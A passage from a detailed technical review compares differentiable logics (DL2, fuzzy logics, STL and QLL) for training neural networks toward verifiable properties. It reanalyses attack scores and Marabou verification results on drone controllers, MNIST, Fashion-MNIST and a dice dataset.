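| Diving fast | Baseline | 0% | 0 | 0.36 |
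| | DL2 | 95.31% | 61 | 1.23 |
| | Fuzzy | 92.19% | 59 | 1.16 |
| Smoothness | Baseline | 0% | 0 | 0.36 |
| | DL2 | 71.88% | 46 | 1.85 |
| | Fuzzy | 93.75% | 60 | 2.17 |

Training with a logic greatly raised every attack score but multiplied the prediction error by 1.8 to 6. The outputs span only 0.012, so the error rose from 3% of that range to between 5.5% and 18%. The attack scores need to be read alongside the error, because a controller that always returned 0.187 would satisfy all four properties but never steer. The paper gives no verified rates.

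The close-to-the-line property is the only one with separate results for all five logics, but it doesn't distinguish between the four fuzzy logics. It joins "at least 0.184" and "at most 0.19" with "and". An output can't be both too low and too high, so at least one condition is always true, which makes the four fuzzy losses mathematically equal. As expected, Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic have the same attack score and almost identical errors. Yager logic's two extra inputs probably come from a numerical detail of the code or from chance.

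DL2's eight-input lead on this property is also hard to attribute to the logic. DL2's penalty for an output that is too high or too low has a slope of 1. If the losses used the raw outputs, the fuzzy penalty's slope stays between about 2.6 and 2.8 over the controller's output range. The fuzzy loss is then nearly a fixed multiple of DL2's, and the automatic balancing that Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues used largely removes such factors. The same holds for the other two properties that limit the output, on which the logics tied or differed by two inputs. The eight-input gap may have arisen early in training, when outputs could lie outside their normal range, or it may be chance.

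On smoothness, there is a plausible reason for the fuzzy loss to do better. Let $k$ be the change in the output divided by the change in the input, and $R$ the size of the change in the input. When $k$ exceeds 0.3, the losses are

$$\text{DL2: } (k-0.3)\,R \qquad\qquad \text{fuzzy: } \frac{k-0.3}{k+0.3}$$

If $k$ is 0.6, the fuzzy loss is 1/3 at any distance $R$. DL2's penalty is 0.3 when $R$ is 1 but only 0.003 when $R$ is 0.01, so DL2 barely penalizes steep changes over short distances, even though they also violate the property. The fuzzy network satisfied the property under attack on 14 more inputs than the DL2 network, but its error was 17% larger.

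This advantage does not hold for every property with a single comparison. In the same paper, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained MNIST networks for standard robustness, with a radius of 0.3 and a limit of 0.05 on the change in the scores. The attack scores were almost equal, at 92.38% for DL2 and 92.18% for the fuzzy loss, but the DL2 network labelled 96.96% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.27% for the network trained with the fuzzy loss.

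### Proofs about controllers

Researchers have retrained ACAS Xu networks and then proved them safe, but no known study has trained them under two or more of the five logics and then verified them. SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, searches for counterexamples, retrains the network with a penalty on them, and runs a verifier once the search finds no more. Its penalty combines Gödel's minimum and maximum with plain differences like DL2's. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* reports that another training method, ART, made all 45 networks safe but lowered accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points.

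The only verified comparison for the glider is a small one. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* used Marabou, through Vehicle, to check controllers trained with DL2 and with Gödel logic, one trained on data alone, and one trained for smoothness without a differentiable logic. For the rule that the glider must pitch down when it is far above the line, the researchers looked for the smallest height above the line from which Marabou could prove the rule, so a lower value is better.

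The result was 27 metres for Gödel logic, 30 for DL2, 30 for the smoothness-trained controller and 46 for the one trained on data alone. The rule is a single comparison, so the Gödel result could stand for any of the four fuzzy logics. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues list position ranges that put the glider at most 45.9 metres above the line. If Marabou used the same ranges, it proved nothing about the data-only controller, because no position is as high as 46 metres. The proof for Gödel logic would then cover about 9% of the range of positions, and the one for DL2 about 7%.

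All four controllers scored 42 metres on the mirror-image rule for a glider below the line. The listed ranges extend only 41.2 metres below the line, so these four proofs probably cover no positions. The rule for a fast dive held for every controller, including the one trained on data alone, at every distance tested. In the other paper, the baseline violated a version of that rule at every random point, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined.

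Neither logic has a verified result for the remaining rule, which is about staying close to the line. The researchers called the proved regions too wide to be useful in practice. They also said they had not fully investigated training with differentiable logics, partly because the networks had different structures and partly because of unresolved problems with Marabou. The three-metre lead for Gödel logic is therefore very weak evidence, particularly without repeated training runs.

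## 2026: all five logics verified side by side

The 2025 experiments either used a property that gave the four fuzzy logics the same loss or did not verify the trained networks. In May 2026, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues published the first study to train networks under all five logics, on properties for which the five losses can differ, and then verify the networks with Marabou. They designed the study to evaluate their own new logic, QLL, and included the five older logics for comparison.

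No later verified comparison of the five logics seems to exist. Flinkow's publication list from mid-2026 contains nothing newer on the subject. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) compares the product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz t-norms, but on MNIST Addition, where a network learns to read digits from the sums of pairs of images. This tests what a network can learn from a rule, not whether a property holds everywhere in a cube.

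### The same settings for every logic

Every network had two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, followed by one hidden layer and an output layer. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, and did not tune any settings for individual logics. They searched for violations with AutoPGD, using 20 steps and 2 restarts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 30 steps and 3 restarts on a new dataset of dice. They report means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

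The program recalculated the weight on the logic loss during training:

$$\lambda = 0.5\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{logic}}\rVert}$$

The double bars give the length of a gradient, which measures how strongly a loss affects the network's weights. With this formula, the logic loss's gradient is always half as long as the prediction loss's, so DL2 gains no advantage from producing larger values. The logics can still differ in the direction of their gradients and in whether those gradients are zero.

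The four fuzzy logics also share a second "and", the minimum. The study trained with the t-norms because only these differ between the logics. Gödel logic's t-norm is the minimum, so its results indicate how the shared "and" would perform.

DL2 ran on every combination of property and dataset, but the fuzzy logics ran on only three of the seven.

| Property | Dataset | Radius | Which of the five logics |
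|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | MNIST | 0.1 | DL2 |
| Strong classification robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | DL2 |
| Classification robustness | MNIST | 0.2 | all five |
| Classification robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | DL2 |
| Clothing/footwear | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | DL2 |
| Not both | Dice | 4/255 | all five |
| Exactly one | Dice | 4/255 | all five |

The clothing/footwear property requires the true class of a garment to score at least as high as every footwear class, and the true class of a shoe to score at least as high as every clothing class.

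The dice dataset consists of 340 colour photographs, 272 for training and 68 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network has to name all three. Opposite faces, such as 1 and 6, are never visible together, so the "not both" property forbids the network from naming both. The "exactly one" property also requires it to name one face from each opposite pair. A network could satisfy both properties without giving the right answers, for example by answering "1, 2 and 3" for every photograph.

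Marabou had 30 seconds to check each image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it checked a fixed random sample of the test images. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 for those two datasets and with the full set of 68 for the dice images.

### Proofs on MNIST

The running example is classification robustness on MNIST, which requires the true digit to keep the highest score throughout the cube. The networks were trained at a radius of 0.2, and Marabou checked them at radii of 0.2 and 0.1.

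| Training | Prediction accuracy | Verified at 0.2 | Timeouts at 0.2 | Verified at 0.1 | Timeouts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 ± 0.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 13.8 ± 23.1% |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4 ± 32.8% | 38.6 ± 40.9% | 12.2 ± 14.7% |
| Gödel | 97.5 ± 0.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.4 ± 0.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 15.8 ± 16.8% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 ± 0.3% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 13.2 ± 16.8% |
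| Product | 97.6 ± 0.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.5 ± 0.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 12.0 ± 5.9% |
| Yager | 97.5 ± 0.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.2 ± 0.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 4.8 ± 3.3% |

Marabou did not prove the property for any image on any network trained with a fuzzy logic, even at half the training radius. At a radius of 0.2, it found a counterexample for at least 99.5% of the images under each fuzzy logic, so timeouts can't explain the lack of proofs there.

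DL2's lead here is therefore a difference in robustness. Even if every timeout counted as a success, no fuzzy logic would exceed 0.5%, while DL2 has proofs for 10.4%. At 0.1, no fuzzy logic could exceed 15.8%, while DL2 has proofs for 38.6%. In the 2025 experiment, DL2's extra proofs might have come from a network that was merely easier to analyse.

DL2's lead at 0.2 is unreliable, though. If the sample was 100 images, the mean and standard deviation imply that about 49 of DL2's 52 proofs came from one of its five networks. With most seeds, DL2 did barely better than the fuzzy logics at the full radius.

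### Attack scores and proofs disagree

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues attacked each network with its own logic's loss and again with a common loss taken from QLL. The baseline has no logic, so they attacked it only with the common loss.

| Training | Random points | Attack with own loss | Attack with common loss | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
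| Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Product | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Yager | 94.8% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each logic's own loss was used for the attack, all four fuzzy logics scored more than 20 points above DL2. Under both the common attack and the verifier, DL2 scored highest and the fuzzy logics scored about the same as the baseline. Choosing a logic by its own attack score would have meant choosing Gödel, whose networks were vulnerable on practically every image.

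The problem seems to be that the attack's twenty search steps found hardly anything that random points missed. For each fuzzy logic, the attack score is only 0.6 to 2.3 points below the score in the random-points column.

The likely cause is a loss that is flat wherever the property already holds and so gives the search no direction, whereas the common loss keeps changing there. If an image of a 7 scores 3.0 for 7 and 2.0 for 9, the common loss rises as the score for 9 approaches the score for 7, so the search can follow it until 9 scores higher.

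The same failure affects training, where it does more harm. About 95% of random points satisfy the property even in a network trained on data alone. Most searches therefore start where the loss is flat, and two restarts per image give few chances to start at a violation. The journal version of the earlier comparison used up to 70 restarts, and the fuzzy logics might do better with that many.

The most likely reason DL2 did better is how the losses behave once the search finds a violation. If the study scored fuzzy comparisons by relative difference, as the earlier experiments did, a comparison is completely false and gives no gradient whenever the true digit's raw score is negative and the rival's is positive. DL2's penalty still falls in that case as the true digit's score rises or the rival's drops. A flat loss where the property holds cannot by itself explain DL2's advantage, because DL2's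 loss is also zero there.

One completely false part of a fuzzy "and" also blocks the gradient from all the others. In Gödel logic, the result depends only on the false part. In Łukasiewicz and Yager logic, the result is already at its limit, and product logic multiplies every other part's slope by zero. With any of these four logics, the network could then learn nothing from an image for which DL2 would provide a full-strength gradient. No experiment has tested this explanation. Doing so would require training with a fuzzy "and" combined with DL2's comparison.

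These results also cast doubt on the earlier traffic-sign ranking, which placed DL2 last of the five logics. That ranking came from attacking each network with its own loss. Those attacks used probabilities and a larger search, so the different losses may have distorted the ranking less, but nobody has repeated the attacks with a common loss or run a verifier.

### Proofs on the dice

On the dice, no logic clearly beat the baseline.

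| Training | Not both: verified | Not both: timeouts | Exactly one: verified | Exactly one: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 5.6 ± 2.4% | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 5.6 ± 3.0% |
| DL2 | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 4.4 ± 3.4% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 6.5 ± 6.7% |
| Gödel | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 5.6 ± 2.4% | 2.9 ± 4.2% | 10.3 ± 2.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 5.6 ± 2.4% | 5.9 ± 6.2% | 8.1 ± 3.1% |
| Product | 12.9 ± 13.2% | 4.4 ± 3.7% | 3.4 ± 3.4% | 10.3 ± 2.9% |
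| Yager | 11.8 ± 11.3% | 6.2 ± 2.4% | 3.4 ± 3.1% | 6.4 ± 0.8% |

With 68 test images, each image accounts for 1.5 percentage points of a single network's result. The highest and lowest results on "not both" differ by little more than one image per network. On "exactly one", Marabou proved the property for an average of four images per baseline network and two to four per network trained with a logic. Every logic's average is below the baseline's, but the differences are far too small to show that training with a logic did harm.

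The fuzzy-logic results for "exactly one" may also come from fewer runs than the other results. Product logic's 3.4% matches 7 out of 204 (three networks times 68 images), and no whole number out of 340 (five networks) rounds to 3.4%. Most of the other fuzzy-logic figures for this property also fit a total of 204, while the DL2 and baseline figures fit 340.

The MNIST reversal does not recur here. On "exactly one", Łukasiewicz and product logic tie for the highest score under attacks with each network's own loss (92.2%), followed by Yager (91.2%), DL2 (90.0%) and Gödel (85.8%), almost the same order as the verified rates. On "not both", Yager logic has the highest attack score and the lowest verified rate. With gaps of one or two images, neither the agreement nor the disagreement means much. The overestimate is similar in size to that on MNIST, with attack scores of 86 to 98% for networks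 with verified rates of 3 to 14%.

#### Networks that training left unchanged

On "not both", Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the baseline to the decimal, including standard deviations, in prediction accuracy (83.8 ± 4.7%) and in verified rate and timeouts at both the full and half radius. Five separately trained networks would be unlikely to reproduce all these figures by chance. The logic loss therefore probably never changed the weights, which would make the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and baseline networks identical for each seed.

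The three rows differ slightly on random points (96.5% for the baseline, 96.8% for the other two) and under the common attack (56.5% against 55.3%). These differences are consistent with the three networks being identical, because both tests involve random draws and can give slightly different results on the same network.

The weighting formula would have scaled up even a tiny logic gradient to half the strength of the prediction loss's gradient, which would have changed the weights. Unless the matching rows come from a mix-up of files, the logic gradient must have been exactly zero, or the program must have discarded it, in each of the roughly 1,700 weight updates of every run.

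The formulas only partly explain a gradient of zero. If the rule compares each face's score with zero, the relative difference is always 0 or 1, so it has no slope. The "not" that the study lists for Gödel logic could also remove the slope, because it is 1 for a completely false statement and 0 for every other. But the first explanation should apply to all four fuzzy logics, and the second should also apply to product logic. The product and Yager networks still differ a little from the baseline.

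If the networks are the same, they provide an unplanned test of the attacks. One set of five networks scores 97.4% against an attack with the Łukasiewicz loss, 95.0% with the Gödel loss and about 55% with the common loss, while the verifier shows that the property holds for at most 18.0% of the images. Changing only the attack's loss moved the score by about 40 points. Even the attack with the common loss missed violations on more than a third of the images, so it cannot replace a verifier.

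### DL2 on the other properties

For the four combinations without fuzzy logics, the only comparison available among the older methods is between DL2 and the baseline.

| Property and dataset | Baseline, full radius | DL2, full radius | DL2 timeouts, full radius | Baseline, half radius | DL2, half radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 29.2 ± 19.8% | 66.6 ± 7.5% | 95.6 ± 2.7% |
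| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 15.2 ± 9.3% | 17.8 ± 6.1% | 41.0 ± 15.0% | 85.0 ± 7.0% |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 12.0 ± 12.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 6.2 ± 13.3% |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6 ± 11.8% | 54.0 ± 11.0% | 85.6 ± 6.7% |

DL2 improved the verified rate in three of the four cases at the full radius and in all four at half the radius, and its prediction accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the baseline's. Its gains of 29 to 44 points on strong classification robustness and clothing/footwear at half the radius are the study's strongest evidence that training with one of the older logics helps. Two caveats from the 2025 experiment still apply. The baseline trained only on unaltered images, and a network can satisfy strong classification robustness by raising all its scores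 together.

(The baseline's 19.0 ± 0.0% on clothing/footwear would mean that five different networks each had exactly 19 proofs, although their rates at half the radius vary by 11 points. It may be a misprint.)

A theory paper by Capucci and colleagues, which shares two authors with the study, cites it as showing that none of the most popular logics turned a low loss into good verification results. That is accurate for the fuzzy logics, but for DL2 it depends on the radius. DL2's 24.2% for strong classification robustness on MNIST is poor, but its 95.6% at half the radius is good.

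In the same paper, Capucci and colleagues see little use in DL2's main theoretical guarantee, that the penalty is zero exactly when the property holds, because they argue that the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. The experiments, however, show that the measured penalty can be zero when the property fails. On strong classification robustness for MNIST, the attack with DL2's own loss ended on an image that satisfied the property for 100% of the test set, so the measured penalty was exactly zero every time. Marabou nevertheless found violations for about 47% of its sample. The guarantee applies to the worst image in the cube, which the attack had not found in these cases.

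### Does shadow-lifting help?

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues conclude that their experiments confirm Varnai and Dimarogonas's hypothesis that training works better with a shadow-lifting "and", one whose value rises whenever either part becomes truer. Their evidence is that the fuzzy logics did consistently worse than the shadow-lifting logics, among which they count DL2, QLL and STL, another newer logic. They add that the range of values each logic uses might also be responsible.

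Product logic is the only one of the four fuzzy logics with the property, and it does not fit the conclusion. It is also the best test case, because it has the same range of truth values as the other three, so any advantage it has over them on a rule built only from "and" should come from how it defines "and".

| Verified rate | Product | Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST, radius 0.2 | 0.0% | all 0.0% |
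| Classification robustness, MNIST, radius 0.1 | 0.0% | all 0.0% |
| Not both, full radius | 12.9% | 11.8–12.4% |
| Not both, half radius | 41.2% | 40.9–45.3% |
| Exactly one, full radius | 3.4% | 2.9–5.9% |
| Exactly one, half radius | 30.9% | 28.9–31.9% |

Product logic did no better than the fuzzy logics that lack the property. The MNIST rows are weak evidence because every rate is zero, so no advantage could appear. On the dice, the rates at half the radius leave plenty of room for an advantage, but the rules there also contain "or" and "not", which could hide a small effect of the "and". Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues remark elsewhere in the paper that Gödel, Yager and product logic perform similarly.

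Product logic's version of shadow-lifting may be too weak to matter. The slope formula that Affeldt and colleagues proved gives each of nine parts with a truth value of 0.9 a slope of only 0.43, compared with 1 for DL2. The definition also covers only non-zero values, so it does not apply once a single comparison is completely false. Shadow-lifting describes only the "and", so it cannot compensate for comparisons that give no gradient.

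DL2's results don't support the hypothesis much either. DL2 has shadow-lifting but did no better than the baseline on the dice. Its largest gains at the full radius were on strong classification robustness, which is a single comparison with no "and" for shadow-lifting to improve.

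## 2026: two newer logics against the older five

The highest verified rates in the 2026 study came from two logics outside the original five. They are STL, the scoring rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for robots, and QLL, the logic that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues set out to test. Marabou proved strong classification robustness for more than 93% of images on networks trained with either logic, compared with at most 24% for DL2.

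### Losses that go below zero

A DL2 or fuzzy loss stops at 0 once the property holds, whereas an STL or QLL loss can keep falling below 0. In both STL and QLL, the value of "x ≤ y" is $x-y$. A positive value is the size of the violation, and a negative value gives the margin by which the comparison holds. "Not" reverses the sign.

The two logics differ in their "and" and "or". Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the values of the parts. QLL uses

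$$\text{and: } \frac1p\log\sum_i e^{p v_i} \qquad\qquad \text{or: } -\frac1p\log\sum_i e^{-p v_i}$$

The first formula, known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth substitute for the maximum. It always lies between the largest value and that value plus $(\log n)/p$. The parameter $p$ is the hardness. As it grows, "and" approaches the largest value (the worst part) and "or" approaches the smallest (the best part). The slope of "and" with respect to part $i$ is

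$$\frac{e^{p v_i}}{\sum_j e^{p v_j}}$$

These slopes are always positive and add up to 1, so each part gets a share of a fixed amount of gradient, and the worst part gets the most. Of the three properties in the impossibility theorem, QLL lacks idempotence, since "a and a" exceeds a by $(\log 2)/p$, which is 0.14 when $p$ is 5.

STL's "and" is a weighted average of all the parts at once. Let $m$ be the largest value and $r_i = v_i/m - 1$. With the sign changed so that lower is truer, the rule of Varnai and Dimarogonas is

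$$m\,\frac{\sum_i e^{(1+\nu)r_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu r_i}} \;\text{ if } m>0 \qquad\qquad \frac{\sum_i v_i\,e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} \;\text{ if } m<0$$

and 0 if $m$ is 0. The parameter ν has the same role as QLL's hardness, and a large ν again gives the maximum.

In the earlier example, an image of a 7 scored 3.0 for 7, 3.5 for 9 and 4.0 for 1, so the two violations are 0.5 and 1.0. The next table gives the loss and its slopes for these scores, and the loss when the rival scores drop to 1.0 and 2.0 so that the property holds.

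| Logic | Loss, rivals at 3.5 and 4.0 | Loss, rivals at 1.0 and 2.0 | Slope for the rival at 3.5 | Slope for the rival at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 0.970 | −1.007 | −0.092 | 1.016 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 1.474 | −0.687 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 1.016 | −0.999 | 0.076 | 0.924 |

STL's slope for the 9 is negative, so training on this image would push the score for 9 up, even though 9 already beats the true digit. With two parts and ν at 5, this happens whenever the smaller violation is less than about 77% of the larger one. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew their "and" could move the wrong way, and showed that any "and" with all the properties they wanted must do so somewhere.

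STL still counts as shadow-lifting under their definition, which covers only points where all the parts are equal. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues list STL as shadow-lifting, but it does not meet the stricter definition they use.

### One comparison, with and without the floor

Strong classification robustness is the cleanest test of the missing floor, because it is a single comparison with no "and" or "or". If $s$ is the true class's score and δ the threshold, the losses are

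$$\text{DL2: } \max(\delta-s,\,0) \qquad\qquad \text{STL and QLL: } \delta-s$$

Unlike STL and QLL, DL2 clips the shortfall at zero. STL and QLL have the same loss here, and their published results match to the last decimal, so they are effectively one experiment.

| Dataset | Loss | Prediction accuracy | Verified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DL2 | 97.6 ± 0.4% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 29.2 ± 19.8% |
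| MNIST | STL and QLL | 97.5 ± 0.3% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 6.6 ± 9.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 87.0 ± 0.5% | 15.2 ± 9.3% | 17.8 ± 6.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | STL and QLL | 86.7 ± 0.6% | 99.0 ± 1.0% | 1.0 ± 1.0% |

For the unclipped loss, proofs and timeouts add up to 100% on both datasets, so Marabou found no counterexamples. Even if every DL2 timeout were a success, DL2 would reach only 53% on MNIST and 33% on Fashion-MNIST. The gap is therefore a real difference in how often the property holds, and it cannot have been caused by how the logics define "and". On Fashion-MNIST it is 84 points, the largest gap between DL2 and a newer logic in the study.

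Clipping can act in two places, one of which is the search for violations. Under DL2, this search stalls wherever the property already holds. The unclipped loss keeps rising as the score falls, so the search moves toward the image with the lowest score.

The other is the weight update. If δ is 0.7 and the worst image the search finds scores 1.5, DL2 does not change the weights. The unclipped loss still raises that score, which builds a margin against worse images that the search missed.

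Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the unclipped loss has a range closer to that of the prediction loss and because its gradient does not vanish. For a single comparison, these two causes are the same, since the clipped and unclipped losses both equal $\delta-s$ whenever the property fails and so can differ only where it holds.

Part of the gain may have little to do with robustness, though. Neither the slope of $\delta-s$ nor the formula that balances the two losses depends on δ, so the threshold (0.7 on MNIST and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST) has no effect on training with STL or QLL. These networks learn to make the true class's score as high as possible throughout the cube, and Marabou then checks whether the score reaches a fairly low threshold. DL2 stops raising the score once it reaches that threshold on the images found during training.

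The unclipped loss also rewards a network without limit for raising all ten scores together, which protects no labels.

The experiments lack an obvious control, which is to train DL2 with a higher threshold, say 5, and verify at 0.7 as before. If that closed most of the gap, the advantage of STL and QLL on this property would be a safety margin that any DL2 user could add by changing one number. A second control would search with the unclipped loss but update the weights with DL2's, which would show whether the clipping hurts training in the search or in the update.

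### Where the "and" matters

If clipping were DL2's only problem, STL and QLL should beat it on the other properties too. The verified rates at the full training radius, with $p$ and ν set to 5, are as follows.

| Property and dataset | Baseline | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 23.2 ± 9.6% |
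| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 87.2 ± 12.3% |
| Not both, dice | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 69.7 ± 17.4% |
| Exactly one, dice | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

On "not both", STL and QLL are both more than 50 points ahead of DL2, which fits the clipping explanation. On classification robustness and clothing/footwear, only QLL improves on DL2. STL does no better than DL2 despite its unclipped comparisons, so something besides the clipping must matter.

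QLL would still lead DL2 on these properties if every DL2 timeout were a success, so its lead does not come merely from networks that are easier to analyse. On MNIST classification robustness, DL2 could reach at most 36.8%, while QLL has proofs for 46.0%. On clothing/footwear, DL2's upper limit is 67.6%, compared with QLL's 87.2%. At half the training radius on MNIST, QLL reached 88.2 ± 2.7%, varying much less than DL2 at 38.6 ± 40.9%, while STL reached 1.4 ± 2.6%.

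Classification robustness is not a clean test of QLL's "and" against STL's, because Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used slightly different formulas for the two. In their version of the property, the true digit must score at least as high as every digit, including itself, and the comparison with itself always has the value 0. STL's "and" does not work properly when one of its parts is exactly 0, so they had to leave that comparison out for STL.

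For QLL, the extra comparison changes the loss considerably. With a single rival whose score exceeds the true digit's by $g$, the loss becomes

$$\frac1p\log\big(1+e^{pg}\big), \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \frac{e^{pg}}{1+e^{pg}}$$

When $p$ is 5, the slope is 0.993 if the rival leads by 1 and 0.007 if it trails by 1. Training therefore concentrates on images where the property fails, but the search still has some slope to follow on images where it holds. With one rival, STL's slope is 1 in both cases, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin on images that are already safe. This may partly explain why training with STL led to no proofs at the full radius.

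Clothing/footwear is the better test because it never compares a class with itself. The two logics therefore start from the same comparisons and differ only in how they combine them. QLL still leads STL by 61 points. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues attribute STL's weaker results to a gradient that differs greatly from that of the maximum. The negative slope in the worked example is an extreme case of this difference.

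However, the negative slope is probably not the main cause. When there are two parts, lowering ν from 5 to 1 confines the negative slope to cases where the smaller value is below about 12% of the larger. Yet STL's verified rate on clothing/footwear rises only from 25.8% to 28.4%.

On clothing/footwear with ν at 5, attacks using STL's loss found violations for 0.2% of the test images, while attacks on the same networks using QLL's loss found them for 43.8%. The STL result is puzzling because, by the formula, a search with STL's loss should mostly raise the score of the closest rival, which is a sensible way to look for a violation. The study does not explain why it found so few.

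### QLL and ordinary adversarial training

The form of QLL's loss raises a question about what the comparison on classification robustness measures. With $p$ at 1 and the self-comparison included, the loss is

$$\log\sum_i e^{f(x)_i-f(x)_c} \;=\; -\log\frac{e^{f(x)_c}}{\sum_i e^{f(x)_i}}$$

The right-hand side is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers. QLL's training term is then the cross-entropy on the worst image in the cube, the loss adversarial training has used since the work of Madry and colleagues. With $p$ at 5, as in the study's runs on this property, the formula also multiplies every score by 5 and divides the result by 5, but the automatic balancing cancels the division.

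The resemblance to cross-entropy is intentional. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues chose QLL's operations to match quantities that machine learning already uses, a principle they call naturality. Their only baseline was trained on unaltered images with no search for violations. Ordinary adversarial training might achieve much of the 46.0% on MNIST without any logic, but they didn't test this.

This result is arguably more damaging to the older logics than being beaten by a rival logic, because they did far worse than a loss function that is almost the standard one. QLL's practical advantage would then lie in properties that have no standard loss, such as clothing/footwear and the dice rules.

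### Does QLL win everywhere?

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues' own tables don't support their claim that QLL achieved substantially higher verified rates than every competing logic on every property they tested. On strong classification robustness, QLL and STL tie exactly. On "exactly one", QLL leads STL by 4 points, but the standard deviations are 9 to 10 points over five seeds, so the gap could easily be chance.

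On "not both", the order depends on the parameter. The study ran four settings of $p$ and ν on this property and on clothing/footwear.

| p or ν | Clothing/footwear, STL | Clothing/footwear, QLL | Not both, STL | Not both, QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 ± 16.0% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 82.4 ± 18.9% | 77.9 ± 3.9% |
| 2 | 27.2 ± 15.0% | 90.4 ± 12.6% | 73.8 ± 16.8% | 82.9 ± 7.2% |
| 5 | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 69.7 ± 17.4% |
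| 10 | 26.6 ± 11.7% | 88.0 ± 11.4% | 71.5 ± 19.4% | 72.1 ± 11.9% |

On "not both", STL is ahead at parameter settings 1 and 5, and QLL at 2 and 10. Their best results, 82.9% and 82.4%, differ by two images out of 340 (68 test images for each of five networks). Quoting the best of four settings favours both logics over DL2, which has no such parameter and so has only one result. But QLL leads DL2 on both properties, and STL leads it on "not both", by too much for this to matter. On clothing/footwear, STL's best result is below DL2's 31.0%.

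QLL clearly beats all its rivals in three of the seven combinations of property and dataset, namely classification robustness on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and clothing/footwear. It clearly beats DL2 in every combination except "exactly one".

The QLL networks' gains came with lower prediction accuracy. On MNIST classification robustness, they labelled 96.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the baseline. On clothing/footwear, they scored between 84.4% and 85.3%, compared with 87.4%. The setting with the most proofs, $p$ = 1, had the lowest accuracy. For most purposes, a verified rate 66 points higher than DL2's is worth this loss, though someone who needs accuracy above all might disagree.

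QLL's designers expected it to benefit because its connectives approach minimum and maximum as $p$ grows. In the table, however, QLL did best with $p$ at 1 or 2, where its "and" is furthest from the maximum. The designers concede that their experiments cannot separate the effect of approximating minimum and maximum from that of the range of values.

A further claim is that attack scores predict verified rates better for QLL than for other logics. This holds on clothing/footwear, where the networks trained with $p$ at 1 had an attack score of 99.4% and a verified rate of 97.4%. On "exactly one", the attack score was 51.5%, but the verifier either proved the property or timed out on only 20.6% of the images. The attack therefore missed violations for at least 30.9% of the images.

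Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues both designed QLL and evaluated it. They used identical settings for every logic, which guards against some kinds of bias, but no outside group has replicated the study. They call their experiments purely demonstrative because the networks and datasets are small and the properties are simple. They say their biggest limitation is that they cannot adequately explain why QLL performs as it does.

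### What the companion paper proves

Capucci is also the first author of the theory paper on QLL, which has no experiments. As evidence that QLL works in training, Capucci and colleagues cite the 2026 study. They call it independent, although Capucci and Komendantskaya are authors of both papers.

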